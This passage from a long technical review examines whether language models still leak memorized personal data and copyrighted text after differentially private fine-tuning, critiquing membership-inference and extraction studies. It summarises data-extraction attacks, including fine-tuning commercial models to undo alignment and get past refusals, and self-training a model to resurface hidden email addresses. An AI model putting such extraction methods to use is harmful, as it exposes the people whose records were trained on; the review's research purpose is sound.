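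The attack classifier may also have had access to the answers. It labelled each passage by finding the most similar sets of scores in a collection built from the shadow models. According to the paper, this collection included the scores of all the test passages, with their correct labels. If a passage's scores from the target model closely resembled its scores from the 64 shadow models, the classifier could have found the right label by matching the passage to itself. The attack worked best when it used the 64 most similar sets of scores, the same number as there were shadow models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The paper does not describe holding any passages back, although it gives the number of passages as 2,650 in one place and 2,560 in another. An AUC of 0.673 is modest enough that these problems could account for much of it.

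### Why membership tests on language models mislead

Similar problems have affected much of the research on language models. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) checks for them with a classifier that never sees the model. This classifier should do no better than chance at separating members from non-members, but on many test sets it does better. Researchers often take older web pages as members and pages written after the model's release as non-members, so a reference to a recent event identifies a text as a non-member. Small differences in how researchers collected the two groups can also reveal which group a text belongs to. Even when the groups match on average, a few unusual texts may be easy to classify, which matters most for scores at low false positive rates.

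The 2024 *SoK* on membership tests applied this check to six published datasets. A classifier that only counted words found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) draws the stricter conclusion that nobody can measure the false positive rate of any test, present or future, without a proper sample of text that the model could have trained on but did not.

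WikiText avoids the worst of these errors because its creators fixed the splits before anyone trained Transformer-XL, so no release date separates the groups. Its splits probably differ less than those in the six datasets, but only a check without the model could show how much those differences contributed to the result.

The problem is clearer in a second study of fine-tuned text models, *Inside the Black Box* (2024). Xin, Li and colleagues took BERT and three similar models, which turn text into numerical features for other tasks, and fine-tuned them without DP to classify text, label names or answer questions. They then tried to identify passages from the Wikipedia and book collections used in pretraining. For BERT, between 77 and 87 per cent of the passages that the attack flagged were members, compared with half of all passages in the test. But the non-members came mainly from other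 kinds of text, including film reviews, which a classifier can distinguish from Wikipedia without any information about pretraining.

Xin and colleagues recognized this objection and repeated the test using GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the members as non-members. Accuracy against BERT fell to between 56 and 61 per cent on the three classification tasks, but stayed at 83 per cent for labelling names and answering questions. They argue that tasks with more detailed outputs leak more about pretraining. But more detailed outputs would also reveal more about the input's style, and the members and their paraphrases still differed in style. In several of the examples printed in the paper, the original passage has no capital letters or punctuation, while the paraphrase has both.

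When researchers remove such differences, most tests of pretraining membership do poorly even with direct access to the base model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. A single pass over a huge dataset may leave little trace of each text, and members and non-members may share so many phrases that they are hard to tell apart. The second explanation matters for personal data because a passage can count as a non-member even though the phone number in it appeared elsewhere in the pretraining data. In that case, a low AUC would be little evidence about the risk to the number's owner.

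### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent membership tests use larger models and often succeed, but most look for the fine-tuning data. *SOFT* (2025) reports AUCs as high as 0.9 against fully fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, identified 14.0 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for earlier work. They measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the probabilities at tokens the model predicted wrongly. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, reached average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words at once.

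The last two methods compare the fine-tuned model with its own base model. This makes them sensitive to what fine-tuning added but cancels out whatever both models retain from pretraining, so they would be poor tools for finding Peter's record. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) targets pretraining data, using differences between the gradients that members and non-members produce. It acknowledges that differences in difficulty between texts interfere with the result.

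Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SynBench*, come closest to the missing experiment. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DP, generated synthetic text, and gave the attacker only that text. They also estimated how much of each fine-tuning dataset was already on the web. One dataset, PsyTAR, contains social media posts about drug side effects, and about 9.5 per cent of it appeared in a large web corpus.

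For some datasets, including PsyTAR, the attack slightly exceeded the theoretical DP limit, though with the DP fine-tuned models this happened only at false positive rates of 80 per cent or more. Sun and colleagues suggest that overlap with the pretraining data might explain it, but their design makes this unlikely, because they randomly decided whether each test record went into the fine-tuning data and started all models of a given size from the same Llama weights. With the base model fixed, overlap can't cause a violation as it did in the experiment with images in both datasets, but chance or a software error could. Sun and colleagues caution that the estimates at these rates depend on few errors and vary from sample to sample.

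In another experiment, they found better evidence of pretraining's influence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B, whose training data is public, on sets of 4,000 sentences from cancer research at ε = 4. The sets differed in the share of sentences that the model had already seen in earlier training. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic text and scored them on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is the performance of a classifier trained on the real sentences. Scores were 1.3 to 3.4 points higher when the model had already seen all the sentences than when it had seen none. A privately fine-tuned generator evidently still draws on its earlier training, but this average effect doesn't show whether any particular sentence was in that training data.

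As of late 2026, no published study appears to test for membership in a generative language model's pretraining data after DP fine-tuning, although Marek and colleagues have formally defined such a test.

Researchers could run the experiment with Hubble's paired models by fine-tuning the standard and perturbed versions on the same private dataset with DP, then comparing the probabilities the two give to each inserted biography. This would be easier in one respect than the attack on image classifiers, because a generative model still gives a probability to the memorized text, so the tester would not need to look for traces in unrelated labels.

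Biographies with a single copy were almost undetectable even in Hubble's base models, so an average over such records would look safe regardless of DP's effect. Biographies with 16 or more copies are the informative cases. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that average membership scores can hide leakage concentrated in a few records, so researchers would also need to report results for individual records.

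## What models still recite after private fine-tuning

A more direct test than membership inference is to check whether a fine-tuned generative model still completes texts that the base model had memorized. Marek and colleagues ran this test at a range of privacy levels in a benchmark that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. After private fine-tuning, the models still completed most of the memorized texts.

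### Models, datasets and methods

The benchmark covers nine open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Seven are Pythia and GPT-Neo models pretrained on the Pile, and two are OLMo models pretrained on other public corpora. For the Pile models, Marek and colleagues used six fine-tuning datasets. To measure how much each dataset differs from the Pile, they converted sentences into numerical vectors and computed the average distance between that dataset's vectors and the Pile's.

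| Fine-tuning data | Relation to the pretraining data | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus2, training part | Included in it | 0.017 |
| BookCorpus2, held-out part | Same source, not included | 0.019 |
| GitHub code, held-out part | Same source, not included | 0.018 |
| Enron emails, held-out part | Same source, not included | 0.020 |
| SAMSum, English chats with summaries | Different source | 0.025 |
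| German Wikipedia | Different source and mostly different language | 0.056 |

The researchers compared full fine-tuning, last-layer training, LoRA and prefix tuning, both with DP, at ε between 0.1 and 100, and without it. The DP guarantee applied to individual 256-token chunks of text. A model that fits its fine-tuning data more closely usually leaks more of it, so the researchers chose learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes that gave the four methods similar losses on held-out text.

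### Recitation of 505 memorized texts

For the recitation test, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1B on either SAMSum or the held-out part of BookCorpus2. They took their test texts from 505 Pile sequences that earlier research had identified as memorized by the larger Pythia 2.8B. A text counted as memorized if greedy decoding from a short prompt reproduced the rest exactly.

After full fine-tuning, last-layer training or LoRA, the model often still recited more than 460 of the 505 texts (91 per cent). After prefix tuning, it often recited fewer than 460, and about 430 (85 per cent) at ε = 0.1. Marek and colleagues call the effect of the first three methods negligible.

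The paper's chart has a labelled line for each fine-tuning method but none for the untouched Pythia 1B, which may not recite all 505 texts that Pythia 2.8B does. A count just above 460 after fine-tuning would mean almost no change if the model originally recited 465 texts, but a loss of up to 45 if it recited all 505. The net loss is therefore at most 9 per cent wherever the count stayed above 460, and at most about 15 per cent for prefix tuning at ε = 0.1.

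Memories can weaken while the count stays steady, because greedy decoding outputs a token as long as it ranks first, however far its probability has fallen. If fine-tuning lowered the probability of each digit of Peter's phone number from 0.98 to 0.6, greedy decoding would still complete the number, but the chance of it appearing in a random sample would fall from 0.82 to 0.006. The counts are compatible with the earlier estimate that fine-tuning noise weakens a memorized record without erasing it. Such weakening is poor protection against an attacker who can choose the decoding method.

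The texts are not typical personal records. When Marek and colleagues searched nine parts of the Pile for texts that Pythia 1B itself had memorized, they found 236, of which 192 were code from GitHub and 18 were Enron emails. Code contains many licence notices and standard passages that recur across thousands of files. The 505 texts may have a different mix, but a model could already recite them perfectly too, so they are probably harder to erase than a phone number the model had only partly memorized.

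### Why prefix tuning gave a lower count

Prefix tuning leaves every base weight unchanged, so it can't have erased anything from the base model. It changes the context in which the model processes the prompt by placing 64 trained vectors ahead of every input, and all later tokens attend to them. At ε = 0.1 those vectors are probably mostly noise, and nothing like them preceded the memorized texts in pretraining. Marek and colleagues also think that noise added to the input is the likely cause.

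Other measurements support this explanation. After fine-tuning Pythia 1B on SAMSum at ε = 8, the team measured its loss on unrelated text.

| Fine-tuning method | Held-out books | German Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.011 | 2.732 | 1.539 |
| Full | 3.015 | 2.730 | 1.541 |
| LoRA | 3.019 | 2.730 | 1.544 |
| Last layer | 3.068 | 2.724 | 1.573 |
| Prefix tuning | 3.150 | 3.278 | 1.768 |

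Full fine-tuning added noise to a billion weights but hardly changed the model's predictions on other text. Prefix tuning raised perplexity on German text by 73 per cent. Its lower recitation count may therefore reflect a general disruption of the model more than a specific effect on memorized text.

General damage to the model can't be the whole explanation, though. At ε = 0.1, prefix tuning on books raised perplexity on held-out books from about 20 to nearly 30. Last-layer training raised it almost as much, to about 28, but Marek and colleagues report no comparable drop in recitation. This may be because noise in the last layer affects only the final scores, where the correct token of a memorized text usually leads by a wide margin, while a noisy prefix disturbs the calculation in all the earlier layers.

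These perplexities limit the result's practical value. In the books experiment, the setting that hid the most memorized text made the model worse at the task it was training for, so a developer would have little reason to release it. Anyone with the weights could also remove the prefix, and users of a closed chat service could try longer or differently worded prompts to recover the memorized text.

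Prefix tuning also had the worst results when Marek and colleagues tried to extract canaries from the fine-tuning data. A company that chose it to hide Peter's number could expose more of its own users' messages.

### Does similar fine-tuning data leak more?

Most of the benchmark measures how much the fine-tuning data leaks and whether that leakage depends on the pretraining data. The main membership test compares the fine-tuned model's loss on a text with a reference model's loss on the same text. In the strongest form of the test, the reference model is another copy of the same base model, which the attacker fine-tunes in the same way on a different part of the same dataset. The table gives AUCs averaged over the four fine-tuning methods. "Similar" data includes all four datasets from the Pile, and "different" data is SAMSum and German Wikipedia.

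| Model | Similar, ε = 8 | Different, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 | Different, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data leaks more at the same ε when it is closer to the pretraining data. The evidence for this is weak. Similar data leaked more in all four models at ε = 8, but in only one at ε = 0.1.

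For Pythia 1B at ε = 8, the gap of 0.05 also depends on a single method, prefix tuning, which had an AUC of 0.90 for similar data and 0.63 for different data. Without prefix tuning, the averages are 0.74 for similar data and 0.76 for different data. Last-layer training showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.70 for similar data and 0.87 for different data. The gap also comes entirely from German Wikipedia, since SAMSum had an average AUC of 0.78, the same as the similar datasets.

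The results at ε = 0.1 have a more serious problem, because they exceed what DP should allow. If members and non-members differ only by chance and δ is negligible, DP limits the AUC at this setting to about 0.525. All the averages in the table are higher, and full fine-tuning of Pythia 1B on GitHub code reached 0.80. Either the training did not deliver the stated guarantee or the attack detected something other than membership. The specially trained reference model is a plausible cause, because the AUCs for Pythia 1B stayed at 0.52 or below when the untouched base model was the reference. If the specially trained model had been trained on the test's non-members, for example, the attack could have been detecting which texts were in that model's training data. The same problem might inflate the figures at ε = 8, where the theoretical limit is too loose to reveal it. It also weakens the paper's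 advice that effective protection requires an ε of 0.1 or less.

An outsider is more likely to have access to the public base model than to a second model fine-tuned on the same kind of private data. With the base model as the reference, the average AUC at ε = 8 was 0.55 for similar data and 0.51 for different data, so the attack was little better than guessing.

The comparison between the two parts of BookCorpus2 is much cleaner, since both contain the same kind of text. At ε = 8, the AUC for text from the pretraining data was within 0.01 of the AUC for held-out text with every fine-tuning method. Marek and colleagues infer that similarity matters more than direct overlap. However, the members and non-members in the overlap test were both in the pretraining data, so the test measured only what fine-tuning added. For Tom, whose number is in both datasets, it leaves out everything the model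 had memorized before fine-tuning.

### Four kinds of audit

Marek and colleagues separate these cases with four audits, each a version of a guessing game. One coin toss decides whether a record goes into the pretraining data, and another decides whether it goes into the fine-tuning data. The attacker receives one or both of the resulting models and guesses the outcome.

| Audit | Models the attacker receives | What the attacker must decide |
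|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base model | Whether the record was in the pretraining data |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned model | Whether it was in the fine-tuning data |
| Joint | Both | Whether it was in the fine-tuning data, knowing whether it was in the pretraining data; or whether it was in both datasets or neither |
| Pretraining after fine-tuning | Both | Whether it was in the pretraining data, knowing that it was not in the fine-tuning data |

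The BookCorpus2 overlap test is a joint audit in which the attacker knows that every record was in the pretraining data. Tom's overall risk corresponds to the "both or neither" version of the audit, which Abascal and colleagues tested with images. The fine-tuning guarantee does not cover that version.

The last audit is the one that concerns Peter. It gives the attacker both the base model and the fine-tuned model. Because the attacker can always ignore the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning can never make the best attack less successful than it was in the pretraining audit. This is realistic when the base model is public, but for a company that keeps its base model secret, an audit that gives the attacker only the fine-tuned model would be more useful.

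The count of recited texts follows this more useful design, since it relies only on the fine-tuned model's output. The audit is incomplete because no version of Pythia was pretrained without the 505 texts for comparison. An exact match with a long passage is still strong evidence of memorization, but standard code and licence text may be partly predictable even if the model hasn't memorized it.

### Facts from pretraining

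Factual knowledge from pretraining also survives. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model pretrained on the Pile, to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They trained it with LoRA on about 20,000 articles, at ε = 16, at ε = 8 and without DP.

They then had the models write articles on 250 topics whose Wikipedia articles were in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data. Another language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the real article supported. For comparison, it includes results for 124 articles about AI from the fine-tuning data, mostly on products and models that GPT-J could not have encountered in pretraining.

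| Model | Topics from pretraining | AI topics from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-J | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 29.5% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 30.6% | 31.6% |

On the pretraining topics, the four scores are within 1.1 points of each other and don't fall as the privacy setting gets stricter. The test could have shown a substantial loss, since the smaller and older GPT-2 XL scored only 17.6 per cent on the same topics. On the AI topics, fine-tuning added nearly five points without DP and nothing at ε = 8. DP limited what the model learned from the new articles without disturbing what it had learned in pretraining.

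In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 with DP on invented facts, repeating some of them 900 times (60 times per pass for 15 passes). At ε = 13 or lower, the model learned none of them. DP-SGD limits new learning by clipping gradients and adding noise to them, but a fact already in the weights can stay there without further gradients.

GPT-J was resilient partly because LoRA left its base weights frozen, so the experiment can't show whether its knowledge would have survived noise in all six billion parameters. Marek and colleagues did use full fine-tuning, but on a smaller model and with a different measure.

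DP fine-tuning made GPT-J less certain, even on pretraining topics. Ramesh and colleagues compared the smallest sets of tokens that held 90 per cent of the probability at each position. These sets were larger with DP, and their overlap with the sets from the model fine-tuned without DP was about 0.70 on pretraining topics and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that DP spread the probabilities out but largely preserved the ranking of the tokens on familiar material. The overlap is an imperfect measure of ranking, because a larger set lowers the score even if every token keeps its rank.

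Such a change would hardly affect greedy decoding, but it would make random sampling less likely to complete a long string.

### Are public facts a fair substitute for personal records?

Many pages repeat a fact found on Wikipedia in different words, so a model has several ways to learn and express it. A private person's phone number, however, may appear only on a few copies of one page. If noise damaged the model's memory of that page, the model could not reconstruct the number from anything else it had learned.

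The edit by Merullo and colleagues removed nearly all exact recitation but left most factual recall intact, so facts and exact strings also seem to depend on different parts of the weights. GPT-J's steady scores therefore don't rule out similar damage to its memorized strings.

The scoring is also less strict. A generated article can lose one claim in twenty and score almost the same, whereas one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. In a human evaluation of the AI articles, the automated checker's agreement with the annotators on whether the source supported a claim was only 0.23 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Random errors in the checker could hide a small real decline.

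Rare records may survive as well. Updates from other training data hardly affected them in the study by Eichin and colleagues, and LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged. Neither reason accounts for the noise that private full fine-tuning adds to every weight, so the GPT-J result is reasonable evidence about general knowledge but only indirect evidence about Peter's number. The 505 memorized texts are closer to Peter's case because they require exact recall, but they don't include a known sample of personal details that each appeared only a few times in the pretraining data.

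### Synthetic text as a substitute for private data

Organizations that can't share sensitive records may want to release synthetic text instead. A common method is to fine-tune a generator on the records with DP, prompt it with labels such as diagnoses, and publish the output. The published text keeps the DP guarantee for the fine-tuning records, by the post-processing rule, but that guarantee doesn't cover the generator's pretraining data.

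Suppose the company in Peter's story releases a million synthetic chat messages so that outside researchers can study customer complaints. If one message in 100,000 happens to include the text that came before Peter's number on the web, and the generator then completes the number 60 per cent of the time, the release would contain about six copies on average. The chance of at least one copy appearing, without anyone attacking the model, would be above 99 per cent. Researchers who believed that every detail was invented might also handle the file less carefully than they would real messages.

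Sun and colleagues compared four ways of producing such text in SynBench, using nine datasets of medical, financial and legal documents. The methods differ in how much they alter the generator:

- DP-Gen fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD and then samples from it.
- DP-Diffusion trains a diffusion model with DP to turn noise into text step by step.
- AUG-PE has an unmodified language model write candidates, then uses noisy statistics from the private data to choose which ones to develop further.
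- EPSVec computes one noisy vector from the private data and adds it to the internal state of an unmodified language model during generation.

AUG-PE and EPSVec never change the base weights, so all of the generator's memorized text remains. AUG-PE's selection step is also more likely to keep a candidate if it contains a memorized passage that closely resembles the private documents. The differential privacy guarantee limits how much any one private document can affect that selection, but not the probability that the generator produces the passage.

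Sun and colleagues found that datasets with greater estimated overlap with pretraining data tended to have higher-quality synthetic text and stronger membership signals. They measured quality with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text matches the real text, and found a rank correlation of 0.76 with overlap (p = 0.04). This is suggestive at best, because there are at most nine data points and text that resembles the web is easier for a language model to imitate anyway. Their controlled experiment with OLMo-2 is better evidence that earlier exposure improves the results, though the gain was small.

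The membership signals are about the fine-tuning data. To detect them, Sun and colleagues tested whether a simple word-sequence model trained on the synthetic text gave an unusual record a higher probability than reference models did. The attack would miss a record that the generator reproduces equally often with or without fine-tuning on it, as one would expect of a record strongly memorized in pretraining.

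Even private data that is hard to obtain can overlap with pretraining data. Researchers must sign an agreement to use the PsyTAR posts about drug side effects, but some of the text was already on the web. A hospital that fine-tuned a generator on such posts could correctly report a small ε even if the generator had already memorized some of them during pretraining.

Strict privacy settings may make the generator depend more on pretraining. On a dataset of sentences from cancer research, a classifier trained on the real text scored 71.7 out of 100. Trained on text from DP-Gen, it scored 48.2 without DP and 11.6 at ε = 4, barely above the 9.1 it could get by always choosing the most common label. At ε = 4, the generator had evidently learned little about the task from fine-tuning, so pretraining probably supplied much of any specific detail in the text.

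The publisher could find and remove all phone numbers and email addresses in the synthetic text. That would protect Peter's number but not a memorized account of an illness that identifies its author without naming them. To find such passages, the publisher would have to compare the text with the generator's pretraining data, which most developers don't release.

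## When later fine-tuning brings older personal data back

Fine-tuning can make a model forget a memorized phone number, much as further pretraining made Hubble's models forget texts inserted early in the run. It can also make the number easier to extract, even if the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it. Researchers have reported this second effect since 2023, mostly for email addresses. This matters for audits because a developer may find no leaks in a model and release it, and a customer's fine-tuning may then bring the data back.

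### Erased and hidden records

When an attempt to extract a record fails, the record may be erased or only hidden. After erasure, the model behaves like one that never trained on the record, under any prompt and after any further training. A hidden record doesn't come out with ordinary prompts, but the weights still hold enough of it for another prompt or more training to bring it out.

Suppose a model has partly forgotten Peter W.'s ten-digit number, so that each correct digit has probability 0.4 and the other nine digits share the rest equally. A random sample then contains the whole number about once in 9,500 tries. Suppose also that fine-tuning on data with no information about Peter makes the model more confident in general, by doubling every gap between logits. The probability of each correct digit rises to 0.8, and that of the whole number rises about a thousandfold, to about 0.11.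 In a model that never trained on Peter's page, all ten digits have the same logit, so the same fine-tuning leaves the number's probability at one in ten billion.

As the example also shows, researchers can distinguish recall from guessing by applying the same fine-tuning to two models, only one of which ever trained on the record. Most studies of data that returns after fine-tuning lack this comparison.

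### Chat models that stop reciting

Alignment, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, can hide memorized text without erasing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes an attack that pushed ChatGPT out of its chat style and made it output training data at 150 times its normal rate. In a later version of that work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples by undoing the alignment of ChatGPT and other commercial models.

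One of the team's methods was to fine-tune a model through OpenAI's public service. Cooper (2026), a co-author of the study, explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the fine-tuned model output passages from *New York Times* articles. The team counted a match only if it ran for at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a match that long can't reasonably be a coincidence.

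Personal details are much shorter, so a match may just be the model's guess if the detail is predictable, such as an email address built from its owner's name.

### Janus

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, tested whether fine-tuning on a few known personal records would bring back others. They couldn't tell which records GPT-2 had seen in pretraining, so they simulated the process by training GPT-2 models on a dataset of personal records and then on Wikipedia articles. After this, the models gave almost none of the records when asked. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 of the original records and asked for the rest. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, the largest model.

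| Detail requested | Records | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, all Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Email addresses outside the company's domain | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Locations of people in court cases | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The first row probably includes many guesses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Enron's work addresses follow a regular format, and they added the second row for that reason. Their other results also suggest guessing. GPT-2 Large gave 15.5 per cent of the addresses after a single example and 32.1 per cent after 30. One example can show a model the format of an Enron address, but it contains nothing about thousands of other employees. When all the examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90 per cent of the model's answers were Yahoo addresses too.

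A model could get some of the locations right just by naming common countries. The social security numbers are better evidence of recall, since nobody can work out a nine-digit number from a username. GPT-2 XL gave 1 correct number before fine-tuning and about 33 after.

Chen and colleagues set aside half of each dataset before training, but they report recovery only for records from the training half. As a control, they could have prompted the fine-tuned models for records from the held-out half, which the models could only have guessed.

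They did compare fine-tuning with putting known records in the prompt, which also shows the model the format but leaves its weights unchanged. With GPT-2 Large, the best prompt recovered 0.40 per cent of addresses outside Enron's domain, while fine-tuning on 20 records recovered 2.13 per cent. Fine-tuning evidently did more than the prompt, though GPT-2 does not learn very well from examples in a prompt.

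Their explanation is that the models had kept most of what they needed to recall the data and lost only the last step. They used a similarity score between 0 and 1 to compare how each layer of the smallest GPT-2 responded to name and address pairs at different stages of training. After the Wikipedia training, most layers still responded much as they had before, but the last layer did not. Fine-tuning on a few pairs brought the last layer close to its earlier state, even for pairs outside the fine-tuning data. This fits the idea of hidden records, but the score compares responses to a whole batch of pairs, so it may reflect what all such pairs have in common and can't show that any one address survived.

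### Commercial fine-tuning services

Chen and colleagues also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on ten Enron records, the model correctly gave 699 of 1,000 other addresses. Without fine-tuning, prompts designed to get around the model's refusals produced many addresses but no correct ones, so the fine-tuning must have done more than stop the model refusing. However, most of the wrong addresses had domains other than Enron's, an error the ten records would have corrected. OpenAI acknowledged the findings.

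Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B through Microsoft's Azure service for less than $20, and it gave no correct Enron addresses. They suggest that its developer, Meta, had left the Enron emails out of the pretraining data. If so, Llama-2 could serve as a rough control, and its score of zero would suggest that GPT-3.5 was recalling addresses rather than guessing them. But zero is surprisingly low even for guessing. Llama-2 had trained on 100 examples in a regular format, and a simple rule for building Enron addresses from names would have got some right. Its fine-tuning may have worked badly.

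### Addresses that surface later in training

Personal data can also return without an attacker. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on it. They saved the model after every tenth of training, prompted each saved version with 25,000 short, unrelated pieces of web text, and searched the output for the inserted addresses.

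Some addresses did not appear at the checkpoint right after the model trained on them, but appeared at a later one. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of all the memorization they found. They saw similar trends with other models and with a collection of legal texts.

Whether an address became extractable evidently depended on the later training data. For four such addresses, the team went back to the point where the model had just trained on the address and continued training on different data, seven times per address. The address became extractable in 35.7 per cent of the runs on average, so further training on just any data was not enough.

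The trigger was usually text containing similar names. Across all the runs, 177 addresses had surfaced late. When the researchers repeated the relevant stretch of training without text that shared a name with these addresses, all but 10 stopped appearing. Some would probably have disappeared anyway, since most runs with fresh data didn't bring them out either. But under 6 per cent still appeared, well below the 35.7 per cent with fresh data, so the overlapping names probably had a real effect.

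A model that has trained on many people called John and many surnames may combine them into a real person's email address by luck, and it has many opportunities to do so in 25,000 long outputs. Borkar and colleagues checked that the base models didn't output the addresses under the same prompts, but those models hadn't yet trained on the new names. Counting the real Enron addresses that the fine-tuned model produced but had never trained on would show how often this happens.

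Borkar and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can expose personal data from pretraining. This conclusion goes beyond their experiment, in which both the addresses and the triggers came from one fine-tuning run. The model's memory of a page from early in pretraining would have had far longer to fade. Their advice to audit data from every stage of training is still sound, because testing only the latest dataset would miss any older record that reappeared.

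### *Sleeping Secrets*

*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent and most careful study of guessing, showed that an attacker can bring older personal data back without any real records. The attacker asks the released model questions of the right kind, selects the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, and trains the model on them with LoRA. Many of these answers are wrong, but they still train the model to connect names with addresses.

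The team trained each model on 3,000 name and address pairs from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text, and tested it on 100 of the pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 addresses each model gave. For methods that involved chance, the figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | Before the attack | After training on its own answers | After training on 50 real records |
|---|---|---|---|
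| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 53.3 | No matching run |

The addresses were easy to guess because the researchers had built each person's name from the address, so they ran several controls on GPT-2 Medium.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
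|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 42 | 63.0 |
| New names, none of them in the 3,000 pairs, used for the attack | 42 | 57.3 |
| Model that never trained on the 100 pairs | 13 | 13.0 |
| Random strings in place of real addresses | 1 | 1.0 |
| Moderate unlearning of the records before the attack | 71 | 71.3 |
| Strong unlearning of the records before the attack | 32 | 32.0 |

The third row gives a comparison that the earlier studies lacked. Li and colleagues added the LoRA matrices from the main experiment to a model with the same training history except for the 100 pairs. That model gave 13 addresses, presumably by guessing, and the attack didn't raise the number. The extra 21 addresses in the main experiment therefore seem to depend on earlier training on those pairs.

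Another possible explanation is that matrices fitted to one model's weights do little when added to another's. The second model gave exactly 13 addresses in all six runs that used added matrices, three from the attack and three from a version of it that chose its training answers at random. The result would be much more convincing if the matrices had also improved the second model's answers about people in its training data.

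The random strings are the closest match to Peter's phone number. Before the Wikipedia training, a GPT-2 model gave 95 of 100 such strings. Afterwards it gave 1, and every version of the attack recovered almost nothing. An earlier version of the attack also had little effect on real addresses outside Enron's domain. It raised the score from 46 to 46.7, while training on real records raised it to 80.7. Li and colleagues conclude that their attack can't recover arbitrary hidden records. They didn't report trying to recover the random strings with real examples, the approach that brought back about 2 per cent of the social security numbers in Janus.

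Unlearning was the only defence they tested. After they used negative preference optimization, which trains a model to give chosen text a lower probability, the attack recovered almost nothing extra. This result, from one model and one method, suggests that deliberately suppressing a record may last better than letting it fade. But even after strong unlearning, the model still output 32 of the 100 addresses.

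### Recall of copyrighted books

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested the largest models in this line of research in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper on the dispute over copyrighted books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of other copyrighted books. The models reproduced passages from these books, in one case more than 460 consecutive words, even when the fine-tuning data came only from a different author, Haruki Murakami.

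Liu and colleagues also report that some models reproduced 85 to 90 per cent of a book. In a reply published in September 2026, Cooper argues that the method behind this figure is invalid because it counts any run of five matching words across 100 attempts at every passage, and five words can easily match by chance. The summaries also contain names, events and phrases from the passage, which a capable model could reassemble into matching text. As a control, Cooper proposes repeating the whole procedure with books published after the models' training ended.

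The current version of the paper gives the lengths of the matches, which support much of this criticism. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, the models covered an average of 48.5 per cent of each book, but 76.6 per cent of the covered words were in matches of fewer than ten words. Only 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more, which is roughly 3 per cent of the text. The results varied widely, however, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 per cent of the children's novel *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words.

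Liu and colleagues also measured chance overlap by comparing books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books, and found an average of 11.1 per cent. This figure accounts for accidental matches but not for any overlap due to a book's own summary, because the text was generated from summaries of different books. There is still no test on books the models had never seen.

Cooper accepts that the long passages are real recall and that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. The clearest example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released as both a base model and a chat model. The base model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book by the disputed measure, including one passage of 2,680 words. The chat model scored 10.5 to 24.5 per cent, and fine-tuning it on Murakami's novels raised that to 49.7 to 80.3 per cent. The exact percentages are unreliable, but alignment can't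 have erased a book from a model if training on another author's novels brings long passages back.

Popular books were easier to recover, probably because many copies and quotations of them are online. The result is therefore better evidence about widely copied text than about a phone number on one web page.

### What differentially private fine-tuning would change

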